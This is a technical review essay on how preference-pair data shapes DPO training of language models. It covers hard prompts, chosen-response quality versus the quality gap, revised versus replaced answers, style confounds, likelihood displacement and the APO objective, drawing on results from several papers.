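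Hard prompts can even be the most useful ones when a model is trained with GRPO instead of DPO. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that GRPO training on the hardest reasoning problems produced the largest gains, up to 47%, and training on easy ones produced the smallest. The paper estimates difficulty from a model's repeated attempts, a measure closer to mean reward than to validation loss. The result shows that a model can learn from some prompts it usually answers badly. It doesn't show that Tulu could have learned more from its hard prompts, because most UltraFeedback prompts are unlike reasoning problems.

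A fair test of the capacity explanation for Tulu would separate the effect of the model from the effect of its training pairs. One could train both Tulu and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs built from Tulu's answers, then on pairs built from Llama's, and compare hard prompts with easier ones each time. If hard prompts hurt Tulu with either set of pairs but never hurt Llama, the limit would be in Tulu. If they hurt both models with Tulu's pairs and neither with Llama's, the pairs would be the cause. Some of the answers would be off-policy, but comparing hard and easier prompts within the same set of pairs would cancel much of that effect.

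Tulu's training records could also help. If Tulu still ranked the improved hard pairs wrongly after several passes over them, it would be failing to learn them. If it ranked them correctly but answered new hard prompts no better, it would be fitting the pairs without generalizing. Neither result alone would show that the number of parameters is the cause, but only the first would fit the claim that the pairs are too hard for the model to learn. If new chosen answers made Tulu clearly better at new prompts of the same kind, with its size and earlier training unchanged, the claim that capacity was the limit would be wrong.

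## Whether DPO depends on how good the chosen response is or on the gap

Better chosen answers brought no gain on Tulu's hard prompts, which is surprising given *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Pan and colleagues started from the same Tulu checkpoint, took most of their prompts from UltraFeedback, and found that DPO's results depended mainly on how good the chosen responses were. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) came close to the opposite conclusion. They improved the same checkpoint with chosen answers no better than what it could already write, and attribute the gain to the quality gap between the two answers in each pair.

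### The model that DPO aims for

Pan and colleagues work out which model would minimise the DPO loss if training could run to the very end. For a given prompt, let the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected answers, independently, from a distribution $\pi_l$. A short way to reach their result is to treat DPO as a guessing game. Take a pair, hide the labels, and call the two answers $y$ and $y'$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y$ is the chosen one is

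$$\frac{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')}{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y') + \pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(y')}{\pi_l(y')}\right).$$

DPO trains the model to make the same guess from its implicit rewards, as $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \hat r_\theta(x,y'))$. The loss is lowest when the guesses match the true probabilities, so the implicit reward of an answer must equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant for the prompt. Writing out the implicit reward and solving for the model gives

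$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

An answer therefore becomes more likely to the extent that it appears more often among the chosen responses than the rejected ones, and a small $\beta$ makes the effect stronger. This holds even if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The formula is simplest when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers are random draws from the reference model. Then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the trained model's answers have exactly the same distribution as the chosen responses. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a hard prompt are good, and the reward model always picks a good answer when there is one. The chosen response is good with probability $1 - 0.99^5 = 4.9\%$ if it is picked from five samples, and $1 - 0.99^{20} = 18.2\%$ if it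 is picked from 20. Training would raise the model's success rate from 1% to these same levels, so by this formula extra sampling should help a great deal on hard prompts.

This example simplifies real training in several ways. Pan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the ratio to the tenth power, and Xiao, Kim and colleagues used 0.01, which raises it to the hundredth. With $\beta = 0.1$ and everything else in the example unchanged, the formula predicts that even the best of five would leave only about one bad answer in 120,000. No real model comes near this, so actual training must stop far short of the optimum.

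The formula also assumes unlimited pairs for each prompt. In practice, each prompt usually has only one, and if that pair is drawn from five samples, 95% of prompts like the one in the example would have no good answer in the pair. Real reward models also make mistakes, and the usual recipe uses the worst of the five answers as the rejected response instead of a random one.

The formula itself doesn't favour the chosen side either, since doubling how often an answer is chosen has the same effect as halving how often it is rejected. Pan and colleagues' case for the chosen side is that the trained model avoids answers that are rare among the chosen responses but not among the rejected ones, because their ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is small. It therefore makes little difference which bad answers are used as the rejected responses. This is reasonable as long as the two sides already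 differ clearly. If the rejected answers are as good as the chosen ones, the ratio is close to one everywhere and the model learns almost nothing from DPO, however good both are.

### When DPO turns into imitation

A second theorem concerns a variant in which the chosen responses stay fixed, while the current model supplies a fresh, random rejected response at every step. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the gradient is roughly

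$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_l \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The second term is zero, because

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

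Pushing down a model's own answers at random has no effect on average, since its probabilities must always add up to one. The remaining term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, multiplied by $\beta/2$. (The next term in the expansion adds a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model.)

The prediction held up well in a test on Tulu. With the best available UltraFeedback answers as the chosen responses, plain imitation reached an LC of 35.8 and online DPO reached 37.6. On a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, imitation scored 18.7 and online DPO scored 19.0.

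Ordinary DPO, with the same chosen answers and the worst available answer as the rejected one, scored 36.5 on UltraFeedback, so imitation gave nearly all of the benefit on AlpacaEval. The contrast with bad answers helped more on other tests. Ordinary DPO scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, against 57.1 for imitation. It was also about three points ahead on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following.

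The theorem does not cover the experiments on hard prompts. Xiao, Kim and colleagues used the lowest-scoring of several answers sampled before training as the rejected response, so the downward push on probability falls on particular bad answers and does not average out to zero.

### Changing one answer at a time

For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues used existing collections to gather five answers, written by various models, to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model ranked each set of five. They then trained Tulu on pairs that kept the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen one, and again on pairs that kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. Each score is the average of three runs, so it is more reliable than the scores from single runs on hard prompts.

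| Answer | Mean reward | LC as the chosen response (worst rejected) | LC as the rejected response (best chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −0.93 | 36.5 | |
| High | −3.22 | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Medium | −4.18 | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| Low | −4.90 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Worst | −8.54 | | 36.5 |

Raising the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points of LC. Lowering the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9, although it changed the reward more. LC rose about 2.7 points for each unit of reward added to the chosen response and about 0.5 for each unit taken from the rejected response. The pattern was the same on the Open Assistant prompts, where raising the chosen response added 5.7 points and lowering the rejected response added 1.3.

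A better chosen response also widens the gap, so the first comparison mixes two effects. Pan and colleagues tried to separate them with four more datasets that combined high or low chosen quality with a large or small gap. For two of these, they kept the chosen responses and replaced the rejected ones.

| Training set | Mean reward of chosen | Mean gap | LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
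| Same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Better chosen responses added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. Widening the gap with the same chosen responses added 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. Pan and colleagues also report larger gains from a wider gap, 3.0 and 4.6 points, but in those comparisons the chosen responses also differed somewhat in quality.

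Easier prompts train better models, so the comparison would be misleading if the high-quality sets had easier prompts. Pan and colleagues do not explicitly say that the sets share their prompts, but their appendix suggests that they do. Swapping rejected responses between sets required responses to the same prompts, and the average gaps after swapping are what one would expect if the prompts were identical. This evidence covers every set except the one with low quality and a large gap. The rejected responses in that set have almost the same average reward as the worst responses across the whole dataset (−8.61 and −8.54), which would be unlikely if its prompts were unusually hard. Prompt difficulty therefore probably explains little of the difference.

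Quality is still confounded with which model wrote the response. In a pool of answers from many models, the best ones probably tend to come from the strongest models and have those models' style and layout. AlpacaEval's judge may reward that style. Scores on the other benchmarks changed much less when the chosen response improved from low to best. For example, accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 79.3 to 80.4, and instruction-following from 76.5 to 77.4.

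Another experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that rejected responses matter little. For 10% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues sampled eight answers from Tulu and put the best of them into the pair. LC rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the other chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Doing this for 20% of the prompts gave no further improvement.

Their main text describes these on-policy answers as rejected responses. If so, replacing a tenth of the rejected responses with them helped more than making every rejected response much worse, which means that who wrote the rejected answer matters more than how bad it is. Their appendix describes a different procedure, in which Tulu's answer becomes the chosen response if it outscores the original. In that case, some of the gain may have come from better chosen responses. Either way, the hard-prompt experiments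 already used on-policy pairs, so they could not gain from this change.

### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is about preference pairs whose chosen answer is no better than what the model can already write. They hypothesize that imitating such an answer does not help and may do harm, but that training the model to prefer it to an even worse answer makes the model write better answers than the chosen one.

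Their clearest demonstration counts the bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before further training. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered the original average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged.

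This result shows the limits of Pan and colleagues' theory, in which training does not directly change the probability of an answer missing from the training pairs. A neural network uses the same weights for all answers, so training on some answers can affect others. Here the model learned to use more headings, and ended up using far more than any response in the data. Pan and colleagues overlook this possibility when they say that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses.

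The effect on overall quality was much milder. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. Training it to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. These opposite results show that DPO does not always amount to imitating the chosen answers.

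They also trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, which guarantees that the chosen answers are no better than what the model can already write. Its average rose slightly, to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs so that it preferred the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop from reversing the pairs shows that the direction of the preference mattered.

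The large-scale test used Tulu and the prompts from its developers' own preference data. In that data, strong models had written the answers and GPT-4o had judged them, which cost about $10,000 for the judging. Geng and colleagues instead generated answers with a small model and an even smaller one from the same family, and always treated the first model's answer as chosen and the second's as rejected.

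| Training data for Tulu | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval LC |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The 3B Qwen model scores 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as untrained Tulu, yet training on its answers raised Tulu's score to almost six points above both. GPT-4o rated these chosen answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data. The size rule matched GPT-4o's preference on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o's preferences did not improve the result.

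Even so, the weakest chosen responses gave the weakest result. They came from the 1.5B Qwen model, which is far worse than Tulu, and training on them produced a smaller gain than the gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. The quality of the chosen responses therefore mattered in these experiments too, mostly when they were worse than what the model being trained could already produce.

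### Why the difference between two bad teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier with two classes. Each classifier is described by a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and a perfect classifier's. The student classifier is trained to prefer one teacher's labels over a worse teacher's. On average, each training step moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions.

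Each teacher's direction has a part that points towards the truth and a part that is error. The better teacher has more of the first part, so subtracting the worse teacher's direction leaves one that still points towards the truth, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors don't cancel, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated errors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they move the student in other directions without making its existing mistakes much worse.

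In symbols, let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the truth. Training initially helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own error. Only the gap between the teachers appears on the left, and their absolute quality does not. The left side shrinks as the student gets better. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random pairs of teachers would help once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

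Assuming random teachers is generous, because language models learn from much the same text and probably share many errors. There is even less reason to expect unrelated errors when the student writes both answers, as in the experiments on hard prompts. Training also has to stop in time, because the student eventually learns the teachers' mistakes. The proof shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs in language models.

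### How far the gap can go

Geng and colleagues trained Tulu with DPO on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to see how the chosen and rejected responses each affect the results. Results improved as the average quality gap between the two responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also stopped making much difference once they came from a model about as good as Tulu. When Tulu was instead trained to imitate the chosen responses, results kept improving as the responses got better. But DPO with the 3B model's responses as the chosen ones beat imitation of the 72B model.

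Tulu got worse after training on two pairings, in which the chosen answers came from the 72B model, the best in the family, and the rejected ones came from the 32B or the 14B model. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is most harmful when both answers are much better than Tulu's own, because Tulu then learns to avoid good behaviour. These two runs are the clearest evidence that an excellent chosen response cannot make up for too small a gap.

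A wide gap is not always enough either. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), several small models did much worse when trained on pairs from two fixed models than on judged pairs from a varied pool. A one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the judged pairs and lost 0.1 from the pairs from two fixed models.

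Curci and colleagues also worked out how easily style can give the chosen answer away. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature, such as headings, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the rejected model uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the answers, can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

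If one model uses headings 70% of the time and the other 20%, headings alone are enough to tell their responses apart with 75% accuracy, without judging quality. Collecting more data from the same two models does not lower that accuracy. On maths problems, a simple classifier using only formatting separated one pair of models perfectly. Drawing answers from nine models, without a judge, improved results for three of the four models tested, but the results stayed well below those from the judged data.

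It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues did so much better with fixed pairs. Answer length may have helped. In their best data, the rejected answers were slightly longer on average than the chosen ones, so Tulu could not lower its loss simply by writing longer answers. In one of Curci and colleagues' main pairings, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time. But Curci and colleagues also tried OLMo 2 pairs with no such length difference, and training on those pairs also went poorly.

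In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training on pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model lowered a stronger student's score by 1.3 points on a test of multi-step questions. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained a model on four kinds of pairs of maths solutions, covering every combination of right and wrong answers in the chosen and rejected solutions. All four kinds raised accuracy, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Something other than the correctness of the final answer must therefore have produced much of the gain. Without a control that reverses the preferences, an improvement after DPO is weak evidence about what the model learned from the pairs.

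Developers of open models have adopted the method anyway. For its reasoning version, *Olmo 3* (2025) built 200,000 pairs with chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, because there were too few open reasoning models to assemble the usual varied pool. For the version without long reasoning, where more models were available, it combined such pairs with judged ones and found that both kinds helped. Because the chosen answers come from a strong model, this success supports using a wide gap more than using weak chosen answers.

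*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model trained on the same kind of pairs. DPO at first lowered its accuracy below that of the SFT checkpoint, although the same recipe had caused no such problem in a conventional network. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. The developers traced the problem to the mechanism that balances work between those parts, and when they switched it off, training on the same pairs improved the model. A DPO run can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the responses.

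### Fitting the results together

Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. UltraFeedback's original answers come from models released in 2023 or earlier, many of them probably weaker than Tulu. Raising the chosen response from low to best quality may therefore have moved it from below Tulu's own level to that level or above, a range where Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters. Pan and colleagues' smallest gaps may also have been wide enough already that widening them did little. Both explanations are uncertain because Pan and colleagues do not report how the reward model scored Tulu's own answers, and the two groups measured gaps on different scales.

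The two papers appear to disagree more than they do partly because they emphasize different benchmarks. Pan and colleagues' largest gains are on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues mostly report an average over many tests of knowledge, maths and programming. On AlpacaEval alone, Geng and colleagues' scores also rose with the quality of the chosen answers, from 15.8 when the answers came from the 1.5B Qwen model to 36.1 when they came from the 3B.

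Pan and colleagues' results are also compatible with the null result on hard prompts. Xiao, Kim and colleagues were already using the best of five answers as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one, the arrangement that worked best for Pan and colleagues. The main experiment in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* measures how much worse DPO does when the chosen response is the second-, third- or fourth-best of five answers instead of the best, so it doesn't test how much a chosen response better than all five would help.

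A rough calculation suggests that gain might be small. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of five answers is on average 0.67 standard deviations above the second best. Going from the best of five to the best of 20 adds almost the same amount, 0.70. Pan and colleagues gained 5.6 points of LC when they moved from the second-best answer to the best on every prompt. If the benefit is proportional to the share of prompts, the same step would add about 2.2 points on 40% of them and about 1.1 on 20%, both too little to distinguish from the noise between single runs. These estimates are probably too high, because answers from many different models vary more than repeated samples from one.

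The answers from the 70B model were probably a bigger improvement in quality, so small quality gains cannot explain why they failed to help. Saturation might explain it, because the best of five samples from a model is normally at least as good as that model's typical answer to the same prompt. Even a poor chosen answer to a hard prompt would then already be at the level beyond which Geng and colleagues saw little benefit from further improvement. They measured that level across a whole dataset, so applying it to individual prompts is a guess. Saturation would explain the flat result with 70B answers on 20% of prompts, but not the large drop at 40%, where every replaced pair contrasted one model's style with another's.

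If the problem with hard prompts is the small gap between chosen and rejected answers, a worse rejected answer might help as much as a better chosen one. One could keep Tulu's own best answer to each hard prompt and reject an answer from a much smaller model. None of these experiments tried this on hard prompts, where it would be riskier than elsewhere because a larger model's answer is not reliably better when both models fail. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, comparison with the correct answer could rank only about a fifth of the pairs, and in most of the others both answers were wrong. The larger model had the better answer in only two-thirds of the reasoning pairs that could be ranked this way.

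## Revising the model's own answer against replacing it with a stronger model's

A stronger model can improve a chosen response by writing a new answer, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct did in the run that lowered Tulu's LC by eight points, or by editing an answer from the model being trained. An edited answer keeps much of the original wording, so the two answers in the pair should differ mainly in what the stronger model tried to improve. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tried both methods on the same prompts, which makes theirs the cleanest comparison. They drew the prompts at random from UltraFeedback and did not sort them by difficulty, so their results apply to prompts in general, not to hard ones specifically.

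### Four datasets from the same prompts

They used 32,000 prompts to build four sets of pairs for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Shared words | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the model's answer | The model's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| Replaced | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | The model's answer | 24% | 1,607 |
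| On-policy judged | The better of two answers by the model | The worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judged | The better of two answers by other models | The worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |

The first set uses Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), which prompts GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher who makes a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needs no correction. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the on-policy pairs. The off-policy pairs reuse UltraFeedback's published answers and ratings, and about 80% of their chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

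The share of words is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in either. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that revision gives the closest pairs "by a wide margin". The margin over replacement is wide, but two ordinary samples from the same model are nearly as similar as an answer and its revision. GPT-4 Turbo evidently changed a good deal when revising. In their printed example, it corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three but also adds a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital. The request for a more engaging answer may have encouraged such additions.

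### Revision did much better than replacement

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, drawn from older benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo checks whether a model's answer matches the known one. Before the extra training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version, 17 points below GPT-4 Turbo, and 40.5% on the August version, which has different questions.

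Each run made 18 passes over its data and saved a checkpoint after each one. The table gives the change in score for the best of the 18 checkpoints and for their average. APO-zero, explained later, is an alternative to the DPO loss.

| Dataset | Training | June, best | June, mean | August, best | August, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| Revised | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
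| Replaced | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |
| Replaced | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 |
| Replaced | SFT on chosen answers | +2.45 | +0.49 | +5.05 | +2.73 |
| On-policy judged | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 |
| On-policy judged | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 |
| Off-policy judged | DPO | +1.10 | −0.74 | +4.30 | +2.85 |

Plain DPO with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers as the chosen responses made the model worse at every checkpoint, on both versions of the test. The model scored 5.6 points higher on the June questions and 8.2 points higher on the August ones when the chosen responses were GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of its answers instead. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers did help when the model simply imitated them, so they were good answers to learn from, and the damage came from contrasting them with the model's own.

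The case for revision over ordinary on-policy pairs is weaker. On the June questions, DPO with revisions gained 3.5 points less than DPO on pairs that GPT-4 Turbo had only judged. On the August questions, the two were level. Judged pairs raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 4.98 points and revisions raised it by 2.65, while replacements lowered it by 2.89, the same order as on the June questions.

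Revisions were clearly ahead only with APO-zero, and the reported gain of 7.65 points is probably too high. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues chose the checkpoint that scored highest on the test itself, while checkpoints in that run gained only 2.93 points on average. They could have chosen a checkpoint using the June questions and reported its score on the August ones. With 988 questions, each score also has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling alone.

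More than half of the 7.65 points came from trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. The model probably did not learn so many facts from 29,000 revised answers to other prompts. It may instead have stated more of the facts it had already learned, or phrased its answers in ways the grader accepted more often. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

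The June results for imitation also contain at least one reporting error, because the best change listed for the off-policy set (−1.95) is lower than the average (−1.63). The identical figures for the revised and on-policy sets may be another error. The conclusion about imitating GPT-4 Turbo does not depend on the June figures alone, because the August results also support it.

### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

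As with the 70B answers, the model could lower its loss by learning GPT-4 Turbo's style instead of what made its answers better. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that implicit rewards on held-out pairs changed in much the same way during training for revised and replaced answers, although one model improved and the other got worse. A developer could not have detected the decline from those rewards alone.

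Length does not explain the difference in this case. DPO lengthened the model's answers by 966 characters with revisions and by 597 with replacements, so the better data produced the longer answers.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPaR*, tested the effect of irrelevant differences more directly. In one task, the model had to write a story that began and ended with given sentences, and the rejected story lacked one of them. In one condition, the chosen response was the same story with the missing sentence added. In the other, it was a different story that met the requirement equally well. Training on the matched pairs improved the model, while training on the different stories made it less accurate than before. In a second task, the model had to write a letter a set number of times, in upper or lower case. When the correct answers were in capitals and the wrong ones in lower case, the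 model quickly learned to use capitals but learned to count less well than it did from matched pairs.

Taking both answers from the stronger model also removes the contrast between sources, a control that the experiment with 70B answers lacked. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired the best and worst of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and compared the results with those from pairs built the same way from the model being trained. The 72B model's pairs gave a much higher LC for a Mistral model with only supervised fine-tuning, but a slightly lower LC for two models with more training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (46.9 against 48.1) and Gemma-2-9B-it (65.8 against 68.4).

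These losses are much smaller than the one D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw when they paired a stronger model's answers with the model's own. So, at least with Qwen, pairing answers from different sources seems to do more harm than training on unfamiliar text. But Gemma's LC was only 57.2 when Wang and colleagues took both answers from another strong model, Athene-70B, so using the same source for both doesn't guarantee a good result.

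Developers can also leave the answers alone and try to limit or cancel the irrelevant difference. For *Olmo 3*, they dropped chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, because the larger model's chosen answers tended to be longer. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a way to cancel differences in style. Suppose the model's own answer is factually wrong in a share $p$ of pairs, and in the rest the two answers differ only in style. The method reverses the style-only pairs and gives each of them a weight of

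$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If every pair pushes equally hard towards the chosen style, the total push is $p - (1-p)w = 0$, and the model can learn only from the factual difference. All three models tested did better with this method than with continued pretraining alone, while ordinary DPO made them worse. The correction requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is often uncertain on hard prompts.

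### How the chosen answer can become less likely

Similar answers cause a different problem, likelihood displacement, in which both answers become less likely. The DPO loss still falls as long as the rejected answer's probability drops further. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving this probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen answer. The lost probability moves to answers outside the pair. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of chosen answers also falls on prompts outside the training set.

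Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reproduced displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Some earlier work had blamed displacement on limited model capacity or on interactions among many training examples, but neither was needed to produce it here.

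Their explanation starts from the vectors that a language model uses to represent words. If $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected words, training raises the log-probability of any other word $z$ in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle,$$

apart from a term that is the same for every $z$. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including much of the meaning "no". What remains may point towards an unrelated word, or even an opposite one.

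For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the model's internal vectors at each position. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A high CHES score predicts displacement, where training makes the chosen answer less likely. Three models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, and the ranking by CHES matched the ranking by displacement every time. Edit distance, which other researchers had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement. Similar wording alone therefore doesn't mean that the chosen answer in a revised pair will become less likely.

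The relative length of the two answers affects the risk of displacement. If $H_l = cH_w$, the score is $(c-1)\lVert H_w\rVert^2$, which is positive when the rejected answer has the larger sum and negative when it has the smaller one. Longer answers usually have larger sums, so a revision that shortens a rambling answer is more likely to cause displacement than one that adds a missing step.

Displacement can do serious damage when both answers have the same fault or the same virtue. Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. A hard prompt with two failed attempts might be similar, and replacing one failure with a success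 would make the two answers more different. This is a guess, since they did not study such prompts. They also note that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following.

### An objective that keeps the chosen answer up

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) to control the two probabilities separately. Its APO-zero version has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

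where $\hat r_\theta$ is the same implicit reward as in DPO. The next table compares the two losses at the start of training and after two changes that produce the same margin.

| State of the pair | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | DPO loss | APO-zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | 1 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| Both down | −1 | −3 | 0.13 | −0.22 |

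DPO gives the last two rows the same loss. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the value used here, a chosen reward of −1 means the model has become about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen answer. APO-zero gives that outcome a higher loss.

APO-zero's gradient also weights the two answers separately. Each answer's weight is $\sigma(\hat r)(1-\sigma(\hat r))$, which is largest when that answer's reward is zero. DPO always gives the upward and downward pushes equal weight, so when the texts are alike, pushing the rejected answer down can lower the chosen one too. In the last row of the table, APO-zero's upward push has a weight of 0.20 and its downward push only 0.05. Once the rejected answer has fallen a long way, training mostly stops pushing it down and keeps raising the chosen one. This makes displacement less likely but does not rule it out.

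On held-out pairs, DPO raised the implicit rewards early in training, as APO-zero did, and then lowered them. Training made eighteen passes over the data, which left plenty of time for the decline, so revisions might have looked better under DPO in a shorter run.

Training on the replaced answers still lowered the score on both versions of the test when the objective was APO-zero. APO-zero keeps the chosen answer likely, but the model can still learn the wrong thing from the differences between the chosen and rejected answers. Raising the probability of the chosen answers also makes sense only if they are better than what the model already writes. Most chosen answers in the off-policy set were worse, and the best objective for that set was APO-down, which lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the rejected one's more. On the revised set, APO-down reduced the score.

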